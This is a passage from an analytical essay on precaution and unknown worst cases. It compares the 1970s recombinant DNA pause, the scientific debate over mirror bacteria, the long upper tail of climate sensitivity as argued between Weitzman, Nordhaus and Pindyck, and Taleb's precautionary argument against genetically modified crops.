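The E. coli strain K-12 turned out to survive poorly in people. Biologists had kept it in laboratories since 1922, and volunteers who swallowed it excreted it for only a few days. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium must settle in the gut, resist the body's defences and pass from person to person, and one added gene would not provide all three abilities. That year biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that a cell has to remove before it can make a working protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove them, so they would rarely make a working protein from a random piece of animal DNA.

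Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH ran the most direct test. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into weakened K-12, then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. No mouse became infected. Some purified forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics argued that this showed a new route of infection. The 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone this kind of experiment, but by the time the NIH team ran it, they could do so safely, in a P4 laboratory and with a strain bred to die outside it.

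The NIH loosened its rules in stages. A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered most containment levels and exempted several kinds of experiment. By the early 1980s researchers could do most work with K-12 in an ordinary laboratory, and in 1982 the NIH replaced its outright prohibitions with case-by-case review. American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria the same year.

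### Wise, lucky or needless?

James Watson soon regretted signing the letter and called the danger imaginary. In 1978 the rules forced a Harvard team to take its work on cloning the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England, because the team had no P4 facility of its own. Berg continued to defend the pause, partly because it had earned the public's trust and probably prevented harsher laws. Other biologists thought the rules were too weak. Erwin Chargaff objected that nobody can recall a new form of life after releasing it.

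As far as anyone can now tell, Watson was right about the hazard, but much of the evidence for his view came from studies prompted by the alarm. In July 1974 nobody had reported feeding K-12 to volunteers to see whether it would survive in them. The pause lasted seven months, too short to learn much about the hazards. The graded rules that followed did more, because they let research continue while scientists gathered evidence, and the NIH could relax each rule separately.

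Biologists were somewhat lucky in their choice of bacterium. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, they used *E. coli* because it grew easily, adapted well to the laboratory and was not virulent. The K-12 strain could not live outside the laboratory, but they did not choose it for that reason. With a hardier species, the early experiments would have been more dangerous and the same rules would have looked more reasonable in hindsight.

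### How a mirror bacterium might escape control

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they differ from their own mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Organisms almost always use right-handed sugars in their DNA and RNA and left-handed amino acids in their proteins. Chemists can now make long stretches of mirror-image DNA and some large mirror-image proteins. These molecules are useful as drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down.

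A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules. Its parts would fit one another as those of an ordinary bacterium do, but would not fit the enzymes and immune receptors of other organisms. Evolution could not produce such a cell from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including people. The 38 scientists included some who had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group had begun as sceptics. They described a chain of steps:

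- **Food.** Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Such nutrients are common in nature and inside animals. Engineers could also enable a mirror strain to digest ordinary glucose.
- **Entry.** Bacteria regularly pass through small gaps in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system usually clears them.
- **Evasion.** To recognise an invader, immune cells cut its proteins into fragments and display them. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.
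- **Infection.** Bacteria that the immune system missed could multiply inside the body. They might not need any special adaptation to their host, so one strain could infect very different species.
- **Spread.** The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Many predators might be unable to digest them, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes make might not affect them. Infected animals would carry them to new places.

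Adamala and colleagues wrote that they "cannot rule out" a global invasion. Their argument is much stronger than the bare argument from ignorance that this phrase would be on its own, because each step is a claim about known biology that other scientists can examine. Experiments already support part of the claim about immunity.

The accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* describes the feasibility and risks at length. In passages that Hanks quoted in The Debrief, it warned that mirror bacteria might drive vulnerable species to extinction, and that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have little chance of preventing large and irreversible harm. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) predicts that only a few existing antibiotics would work in human patients. It should be possible to develop new drugs and vaccines, but probably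 not to protect every threatened species.

### How far off, and what to forbid

Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. Once biologists can assemble a living bacterium entirely from ordinary synthetic parts, they could repeat the process with mirror parts. They could also convert an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one step by step. Two of the scientists later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, thought that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might succeed sooner.

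The 2024 paper recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria, even weakened ones, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is much stricter than Asilomar, where weakened strains were the main safeguard. Adamala and colleagues objected that a weakened mirror strain might evolve to overcome its weaknesses, that anyone who had it could remove them fairly easily, and that laboratories have accidents. They also wanted to prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and to consider monitoring sales of the chemicals needed for mirror DNA. They proposed no new limits on research into mirror molecules as drugs.

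The ban on making mirror bacteria themselves would sacrifice little if its proponents are right about the bacteria's benefits. Mirror bacteria could produce mirror drugs, but chemists can make those drugs by other means. The case therefore resembles that of Hansson's visitor to the arms factory, who loses nothing by putting down a pistol that might be loaded.

Official bodies have mostly accepted the warning. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings. Scientists also discussed the danger that year at Asilomar, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines and warned that progress with mirror parts could enable more people to attempt a whole organism. A draft report from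 UNESCO's bioethics committee proposed a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells, which would be unenforceable. Cuéllar and colleagues also urged public and private funders to commit not to pay for research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the 2024 warning do not believe that anyone is actively pursuing that goal.

### The objections

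Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who builds mirror-image molecules, is the best-known critic. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he said that creating a mirror organism "lies far beyond the reach of present-day science". *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) called for an effort to bring the opposing views together and, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, argued that people were exaggerating the risks. Futurism also quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, who thinks the risks are worth considering but says "we should not restrict research too early".

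Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, agrees in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that a mirror bacterium might in principle evade recognition. But he says nobody knows whether one would be viable or able to compete outside tightly controlled conditions.

Robinson's objection concerns the danger itself, while the time it would take to build mirror bacteria mainly affects when to act. Adamala and colleagues also think mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, and consider that a good reason to act now, while nobody has invested much in building them. The long timeline does weaken the case for restricting earlier steps, since banning something today that has uses of its own would mean losing years of benefits while the danger was still remote.

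The mirror ribosome is the hardest such case. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome could make large mirror proteins that chemists now have to make in pieces and join, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. The WHO reports that some scientists consider building one a red line.

The US National Academies held a workshop on these questions in September 2025, at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit advised by some of the scientists behind the 2024 warning. In the proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Researchers can already make proteins in a test tube by mixing purified parts of a cell. If such a mixture could reproduce all its own parts, including the ribosome, someone might put it inside a membrane and get a cell. Joel Schneider replied that significant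 technical hurdles might remain between making a mirror ribosome and making a mirror cell. Another speaker, Romy Chakraborty, thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

The law professor Alta Charo warned the workshop about bans with vague boundaries. American laws of the 1990s against human cloning often covered laboratory work unrelated to making babies. She also recalled that an official threat assessment in 2016 listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction, and later assessments stopped mentioning it.

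GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that public agencies in the United States, China and Europe funded the early research, while much of the recent campaign against mirror life has had links to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. Those links are a reason to want independent reviews such as the German one, but they don't show that the biology is wrong. The scientists who gave up their hopes of making mirror life were also arguing against their professional interests.

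### Can anyone test the danger in small steps?

Biologists could test recombinant DNA almost from the start. They could put one piece of DNA into one weakened strain, give the strain to a few mice and watch what happened. A bad result would mean a few sick mice in a sealed room. Biologists learned something from each result about the next experiment, so the time gained through the safeguards was useful, as the theory of the value of waiting requires.

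The equivalent test of a mirror bacterium would be to make one and see whether it infects animals. But making one is what Adamala and colleagues most want to prevent. Even a small test of the whole organism would carry much of the danger it was meant to measure, because others could copy the method and the first strain might escape containment.

Biologists can still test the steps separately. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, so experiments with them carry little risk of spread. *Beyond the immune system* (Wang, 2026) reported preliminary work in which mice made antibodies against mirror peptides (short pieces of protein) attached to other molecules, especially when the injection also contained an immune stimulant. Nobody has shown that such antibodies would protect an animal. At the National Academies workshop, Kamat (2025, in *Mirror Image Biology*) pointed out that some defences do not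 depend on handedness, such as the reactive oxygen compounds that immune cells use to attack microbes. These defences might still work against mirror cells, but more slowly.

Some tests don't require mirror molecules. Biologists could find out whether blood or soil contains enough achiral nutrients by disabling an ordinary bacterium's ability to use chiral ones and seeing whether it still grows there. People born without certain immune sensors often suffer severe bacterial infections, which gives some idea of how much it would matter if those sensors failed to detect mirror cells.

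Such experiments can more easily weaken the case that mirror bacteria are dangerous than confirm it. An infection requires every step, from finding nutrients to evading the immune system, so strong evidence against any one step would make infection much less likely. If mirror cells starved in the bloodstream, for example, it would matter less whether antibodies could recognise them. Evidence that every step is plausible would still leave doubt about how the steps work together in a living animal. It would be even harder to predict from experiments on separate steps how an organism would spread through soil and sea.

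Evidence from nature also does little to settle how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Scientists at Asilomar could treat some gene transfers as nearly safe because bacteria already made them, and physicists assessing particle colliders could count the cosmic rays that had struck the Moon without destroying it. No one has found a mirror organism. Such cells might fail whenever they arise, but it seems more likely that they have never arisen, because evolution cannot turn ordinary life into mirror life.

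The two restraints also differ in how they could end. The signatories of 1974 asked for a meeting within months, and the NIH later had specific rules that it could relax as results arrived. Adamala and colleagues would lift their ban if "compelling evidence" of safety appeared, but they name no experiment that would provide it. Charo told the workshop that a moratorium without such criteria is a prohibition in disguise. That may be acceptable for the mirror bacterium itself, since its benefits are few. But regulators would need to say in advance which findings about food, immunity or predators would lead them to loosen or tighten the limits on the mirror ribosome and other parts with medical uses.

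## Climate sensitivity without a known upper limit

Carbon dioxide warms the Earth by absorbing heat that would otherwise escape to space. Scientists have known this since the nineteenth century, so we can see how the harm could come about without imagining a new organism or machine. But for decades they could not say how large the warming might become.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays there. The concentration was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation, so doubling it would mean about 560 ppm. In 1979 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated the sensitivity at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments,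 still gave the same range in 2001.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) raised the lower end to 2°C and gave a best estimate of about 3°C. It added that "values substantially higher than 4.5°C cannot be excluded". Models with such values matched observations less well, but the mismatch was not large enough for the panel to name a maximum.

### Why feedback stretches the upper end

On its own, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by only about 1.2°C. Feedbacks add the rest. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too. If f is the extra warming that these processes add for each degree of warming, the first 1.2°C brings another 1.2 × f, which brings another 1.2 × f², and so on. The total is

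climate sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f).

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this formula to explain why the upper end was so hard to pin down. Climate models typically gave an average f of about 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Moving up or down from the average in steps of that size gives these sensitivities:

| f | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
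|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2.0°C | 2.5°C | 3.4°C | 5.5°C | 13.3°C |

The steps in f are equal, but the first adds half a degree and the last adds almost 8°C. Scientists who are equally unsure in both directions about the feedbacks will therefore be much less sure how high the sensitivity might be than how low. In the formula, sensitivity rises without limit as f approaches 1, where the warming would run away, a case Roe and Baker call unphysical.

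Clouds contributed most of the uncertainty about f, but Roe and Baker found that better research on them would help less than people hoped. By their formula, halving the standard deviation of f from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the chance of a sensitivity above 8°C from about 16% to 2%, but leaves the chance of one between 4.5 and 8°C at about 18%. They expected little change in the IPCC's next range. In their review *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes*, Knutti and Hegerl (2008) also saw "fundamental difficulties in ruling out higher values".

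### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what this long upper tail should mean for policy. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem, under which an ordinary expected-utility calculation can fail to give any finite answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. **Limited data leave a fat tail.** Suppose that possible outcomes follow a bell curve. If analysts know how wide the curve is, extreme outcomes become rare extremely fast. If they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, they must allow for the chance that the true curve is wider. Averaging over the possible widths gives a new curve whose extremes become rarer much more slowly, in proportion to a power of their size.
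2. **Losses grow steeply.** Weitzman assumes that each extra degree of warming removes a constant proportion of what people have left to consume. He also assumes that an extra unit of consumption matters more to people the poorer they are, with no limit as they approach having nothing. The value of that extra unit then grows exponentially with warming.
3. **The losses win.** As warming increases, exponential growth in the losses eventually outruns any decline in probability that follows a power, so the expected loss is infinite.

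Strictly, the infinite quantity is the amount that people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. Any finite number of observations can make the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make that amount finite.

Nobody can give up an infinite amount, so Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption cannot fall. Under his theorem, the amount people would give up grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. He derives the floor from the price a society would put on its own survival, though he admits that nobody knows that price. If it is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%.

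Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compares two probability curves for climate sensitivity. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 6°C is about 6% on the fat-tailed curve and 2% on the thin-tailed one. For more than 10°C, the chances are 1.4% and less than one in a million, a roughly 20,000-fold difference. It is hard to tell the two curves apart using evidence about the middle of the range, yet they imply very different dangers.

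### When a missing ceiling changes the answer

A simpler example shows what a ceiling on harm does to the average. Suppose that the chance of harm greater than h is h<sup>−a</sup>, for any h of at least 1. A smaller a means a fatter tail. If something caps the harm at M, the average harm is

1 + (M<sup>1−a</sup> − 1) / (1 − a).

The table gives this average for two values of a. The last column uses the same probabilities as the column before it but squares each harm, as people might if they thought a loss twice as large was four times as bad.

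| Cap on harm | a = 0.9 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.5, harm squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 11 | 2.9 | 123 |
| A million | 31 | 3.0 | 4,000 |
| A billion | 70 | 3.0 | 126,000 |

With a = 0.9, the cap matters a great deal because the average harm keeps rising as the cap rises, and is infinite without one. With a = 1.5, the average is 3 even without a cap, so learning that harm could never exceed a thousand would give someone almost no reason to change plans.

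Economists call both of these tails fat because both follow a power law, but a fat tail alone does not make the cap important. The tail has to be fat relative to how steeply the losses are weighted, which is why the cap matters again in the last column. The no-known-ceiling argument therefore lacks a premise, because someone who knows only that no limit on the harm has been found does not know a, and without it cannot tell whether the missing limit should affect the decision.

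### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, accepted that extreme events can matter enormously but thought the theorem applied only in special conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) first objected to the assumption that losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. Suppose that an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Weitzman's assumption implies that people should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should. If the end of consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite.

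Nordhaus also doubted that the tail was fat enough to produce the infinite result. He examined economic collapses in two historical databases and found that extreme falls in consumption were too rare. He argued that evidence from past climates supports a secure, though fairly high, upper bound on climate sensitivity. The evidence from economic history is weaker, since no past collapse resulted from the kind of warming Weitzman had in mind.

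He also objects that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policies. A fat tail is a reason to act only to the extent that the action makes the tail thinner. If nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, for example, the damage they would do would be the same whatever people chose, so it should not affect how much people spend on deflecting smaller ones.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed that placing unlimited value on the last units of consumption "makes little sense". In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he showed that any limit on that value makes the expected loss finite, even with a fat tail. He also showed that, with such a limit, a thin-tailed curve can justify spending *more* on cutting emissions than a fat-tailed one.

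By Weitzman's figures, if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 800 ppm of carbon dioxide, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 38% on a fat-tailed curve and 42% on a thin-tailed one. The chance of at least 10°C is 4.8% on the fat-tailed curve and 0.64% on the thin-tailed one. The fat-tailed curve therefore has more probability above 10°C but less between 5 and 10°C. If warming above 10°C were less than about twice as bad as warming between 5 and 10°C, the thin-tailed curve would give the larger expected loss from warming above 5°C. The case for strong action on climate change therefore does not require a fat tail, let alone the absence of a known upper limit.

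### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman answered that his critics had focused on the infinity, which he called a "side show". Anyone can remove it by capping the losses, cutting off the tail or changing the utility function. The result is then finite but depends heavily on where the analyst put the cap, as in the first column of the table above. He thought economists should admit this instead of presenting one precise figure.

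Weitzman gave a rough calculation to show how hard it is to find a comfortable cap. Americans typically act as if avoiding one death were worth about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If 10°C of warming would kill everyone and has about a one in 20 chance of happening, each person should be willing to give up about ten years' income to avoid it. He said this estimate had many serious flaws and was "extraordinarily nonrobust". Indeed, replacing his fat-tailed curve with the thin-tailed one reduces the ten years to a little over one.

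Standard models gave less alarming results partly because they included only modest damage at high temperatures. In the formula that Nordhaus used, 10°C of warming costs 19% of the world's output, so output that would otherwise grow 55-fold over two centuries would grow 44-fold. Nordhaus had designed the formula for small temperature changes, as Weitzman acknowledged. But a 19% loss seems low given a study of heat stress that Weitzman cited, which found that warming of 11 to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population, at least once a year, to heat that kills within about six hours.

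Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, also addressed the suggestion that people could wait, learn how sensitive the climate is and change course. This works for pollutants that leave the air quickly, but much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. In his 2011 article he estimated that if concentrations peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, about 650 ppm would remain after a century and 500 ppm after a thousand years. More hopefully, the highest temperatures would be delayed because the oceans must first absorb a great deal of heat. Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe* describes later work by Roe on how this delay affects the weight the tail deserves.

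Nordhaus had warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would face an endless supply of infinitely bad possibilities. Weitzman thought there were about half a dozen serious candidates, including pandemics, strangelets and "runaway computer systems", and that each deserved its own rough estimate. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past impacts. His method therefore treats an unknown limit as a reason to investigate a danger, then ranks dangers by how much evidence there is about the tail.

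Weitzman said that fat tails favour stronger cuts in emissions, but that he did not know how much stronger. He did not claim that the lack of a known upper limit on climate sensitivity could justify unlimited spending, which is the idea Nordhaus's objections refute. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how likely extreme warming is.

### How the range narrowed

Progress came mainly from combining different kinds of evidence. A single record of past temperatures may be compatible with a very high sensitivity, but a high value has to fit all the records. In an early example described by the IPCC in 2007, reconstructions of the climate before modern measurements gave a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 8.6°C, and adding evidence from the late twentieth century narrowed it to 1.5 to 6.2°C.

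In 2013 the IPCC returned its official range to Charney's 1.5 to 4.5°C, close to what Roe and Baker had predicted. In *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined research on individual feedbacks with evidence from the warming since industrialisation and the climates of the distant past. They found a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. When they varied their assumptions, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

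The best evidence against high values came from the last ice age, which was at its coldest about 20,000 years ago. There was less carbon dioxide in the air then, and ice sheets reflected more sunlight. If the climate were extremely sensitive, these changes would have made the planet much colder than it was. The ice age was a natural experiment on the whole climate system, which scientists lacked for mirror bacteria.

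The IPCC's 2021 assessment reached similar conclusions, with a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Scientists still disagree about the upper end. In 2023 James Hansen and colleagues, who also relied heavily on ice-age evidence, put the sensitivity at about 4.8°C. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues reanalysed the last ice age and lowered the top of the 5–95% range to about 4°C.

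None of these assessments established a maximum. They made very high values considerably less likely, which in the capped-harm example is like learning that a is larger rather than discovering a cap. In 2009 Weitzman averaged 22 published studies and concluded that there was about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C. In the 2020 assessment, there was a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 4.7°C.

This also reduces a danger that ordinary estimates of climate sensitivity leave out. Warming could release carbon from thawing permafrost and other natural stores, and Weitzman used an estimate that this would add 0.067 to f. That would raise a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but it would raise 7°C to about 11.5°C. Starting from 4.7°C, the same calculation gives about 6.4°C. The estimate is crude, and the narrower range doesn't settle how much damage a given amount of warming would do, which Weitzman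 considered at least as uncertain.

Climate sensitivity shows that the lack of a known upper limit can be temporary but still last a long time. Scientists took about four decades after Charney's report to clearly narrow the range, despite vast increases in computing power and in the number of people working on the question. In 2007 Roe and Baker had good reasons to expect the uncertainty to persist. They were right that studying feedbacks one by one would not remove it quickly, but evidence from past climates could limit the total feedback without settling the size of each one.

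Meanwhile, the concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 337 ppm in 1979 to 414 ppm in 2020. Governments that waited for an upper limit would have let much of that increase happen before acting. They had no need to wait, because median warming at the equivalent of 700 ppm is 4°C on both of Weitzman's curves, which was reason enough to cut emissions whatever the shape of the tail. The lack of an upper limit affected how much further to cut them, and governments could have revised that part of the policy as evidence about the ice age came in. In 1979, however, nobody could have said whether that revision would come in five years or forty.

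## Genetically modified crops and the argument from ruin

The economists who disagreed about climate catastrophe all cared how probable it was. Taleb, Read and three colleagues (2014), however, argued in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that for one class of dangers even a tiny probability is reason enough for precaution. They called for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. The lead author, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, is a former trader who writes about rare and extreme events.

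The argument depends on a distinction between local and systemic harm. A car crash does not make other drivers crash, but a pandemic or a banking panic spreads from one victim to the next and may reach everybody. Taleb and colleagues accept weighing costs against benefits when the harm is local. When it could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, meaning an irrecoverable loss, they want people to avoid the activity unless its backers can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

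Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning fails here because ruin is an infinite loss. They add up destruction over all the time it lasts, so a total loss that lasts for ever outweighs any finite benefit, however improbable the loss. As in the collider case, counting a loss as infinite makes every chance of it, large or small, equally bad. The extinction of a single beetle species also lasts for ever, so by the same reasoning it would be an infinite loss too. Taleb and colleagues avoid the worst of these results by limiting the principle to whole systems and by treating some risks as practically zero. They point out that the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations every day for three billion years, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end life on it.

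### How small risks add up

Their argument about repetition is better, because it works even if the loss is finite. Someone who takes a small risk of ruin once, survives, and decides on the same grounds to take it again will eventually be ruined. If each trial carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n trials is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each trial has a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the figure Taleb and colleagues use as an illustration, the chance of surviving 10,000 trials is about 37%. The chance of surviving 50,000 is less than 1%.

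This arithmetic assumes that the risk does not fall with experience. The table compares this case with two others that have the same risk on the first trial.

| Trials | Same risk every time | Risk falls with experience | Harmless or dangerous, nobody knows which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

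In the third column, people learn from each trial, so the tenth trial carries a tenth of the original risk and the hundredth carries a hundredth. In the last column, the technology has a 99% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of carrying a one-in-100 risk in every trial. Survival never falls below 99% in that column, and after a few hundred safe trials the technology is almost certainly harmless.

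A gambler at a roulette wheel is in the first situation, since the odds are the same on every spin. Crops look more like a mixture of the other two. Growers and regulators can withdraw a bad variety, and much of the uncertainty is about whether a given kind of modification is dangerous at all. But lessons from one kind of modification may not apply to the next. The definition of a trial also matters. If each growing season is a trial, 10,000 trials take 10,000 years, but if each new variety is a trial, they could take much less time.

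### Why crops and not reactors

Taleb and colleagues would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power, as long as its use stays small enough for the threats to remain local. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but they argue that scientists have studied radiation extensively and that the damage from one reactor is far from global.

Genetically modified crops grow and reproduce outdoors, unlike the weakened bacteria that biologists kept in sealed laboratories in the 1970s. Their pollen can carry engineered genes into wild relatives, and nobody could remove those genes afterwards. People also eat modified crops nearly everywhere. By 2014 almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were modified. Farmers plant the same few varieties over huge areas, so one hidden flaw could affect a large part of the food supply at once.

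Taleb and colleagues argue that traditional breeding carries less risk than genetic engineering because it works from the bottom up. A breeder makes small changes, and a harmful variety dies out locally before many people depend on it. Genetic engineers work from the top down, making a targeted change and distributing it across continents within a few years.

The distinction between local and systemic harm is useful but hard to draw. Taleb and colleagues exempt antibiotics if their use remains local, yet they also list resistant bacteria, which cross borders at least as easily as maize pollen, among the unintended effects of antibiotics.

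### The missing catastrophe

Critics mainly object that nobody has said how modified crops would ruin the world. The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, reconstructed the scenario: a modified crop becomes so desirable that the whole world plants it, a new disease wipes it out, and humanity starves. The group thinks this scenario ignores basic biological constraints. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, Ropeik, a writer on risk, accepts the logic of avoiding ruin but notes that none of the studies of harm that Taleb and colleagues cite is evidence of planetary ruin.

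The biologist Trevor Charles asked Taleb, Read and colleagues for examples of mechanisms. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re* (2014), they pointed to bank failures, power cuts and epidemics. They wrote that the details differ but in each case harm spreads through connected parts, and that modified crops are connecting ecosystems that used to be separate. They added that under their principle "we do not need evidence of harm", because with ruin the evidence would come too late.

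The comparison between banks and crops leaves out a step. When a bank fails, its unpaid debts damage other banks, so the harm itself spreads. What spreads from a modified crop is a gene, and a gene that protects maize from caterpillars could reach every maize field on Earth without starving anyone. Its ability to spread shows how far any harm could reach, but not that it would cause harm. For mirror bacteria, by contrast, biologists explained both why the organism might spread and why it might kill what it infected.

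Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubt about scientific models is a reason for more caution, because wider uncertainty makes extreme outcomes, including ruin, more likely. This is close to the no-known-ceiling argument and has the same gap, since it still needs a reason to think ruin is possible.

They reply to biologists who question their expertise that nobody asks a carpenter to calculate the odds at roulette, although carpenters build the wheels. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote on his blog that he liked this answer and was generally sympathetic to their approach (Gelman 2015). But a probabilist cannot work out the odds without knowing how many slots the wheel has, and for crops the equivalent information has to come from biology.

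### Is conventional breeding any different?

Another objection is that ordinary breeding fits the same description. *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter in *Nature Biotechnology*, argues that the usual definitions group together very different products because they contain spliced DNA, but omit similar plants that breeders make by other methods. One such method is mutation breeding, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the plants that turn out well.

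In their reply to Charles, Taleb and colleagues cited a 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that ranked breeding methods by how likely they were to cause unintended genetic effects. Three of the four riskiest methods were forms of genetic engineering. However, mutation breeding was the riskiest, and one form of engineering, which uses a soil bacterium to move genes between closely related species, ranked safer than an ordinary cross between such species.

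Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, who wrote *The Precautionary Principle*, answered that the ranking concerned genetic effects, whereas they care about effects on whole organisms and ecosystems. Random mutations mostly change single letters of DNA, and heavy doses tend to produce feeble plants rather than dangerous ones. Breeding could never put a fish gene into a tomato. On their project page, they now say that by modified organisms they mean transgenic ones, which contain genes transferred by engineers. This narrower objection is easier to defend, but the ranking still counts against a sharp division between safe breeding and dangerous engineering. The danger of a uniform food supply does not depend on engineering either, and their own example of it is the nineteenth-century potato famine.

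### What a ban would cost

In an essay excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, the journalist Ronald Bailey argued that a ban would be "a great moral wrong" because it would deny people known benefits over an unsupported fear. Supporters of modified crops often cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, which found that the crops had on average raised yields by 22%, reduced pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%.

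Taleb and colleagues compare using famine as an argument for modified crops to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policies, and say that the maize Americans turn into fuel could feed two-thirds of a billion people. They suggest adding vitamins to food as an alternative to golden rice, which engineers modified to supply a precursor of vitamin A.

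If cheap alternatives exist, a ban would sacrifice little, but this is an ordinary argument about costs and benefits, and it needs evidence for each crop. In Russian roulette the revolver is known to contain a bullet, so the comparison also assumes that genetically modified crops carry a risk of ruin, which is the point in dispute.

### The record since the 1990s

Farmers began large-scale commercial planting of modified crops in the mid-1990s. By 2015 these crops covered about 12% of the world's planted cropland and 83% of the land planted with soybeans. A committee of 20 experts reviewed the results in the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). The committee heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments. It also used data from about 900 studies, according to ISAAA's *U.S. National Academies Find Biotech Crops Not Harmful to Human Health* (2016).

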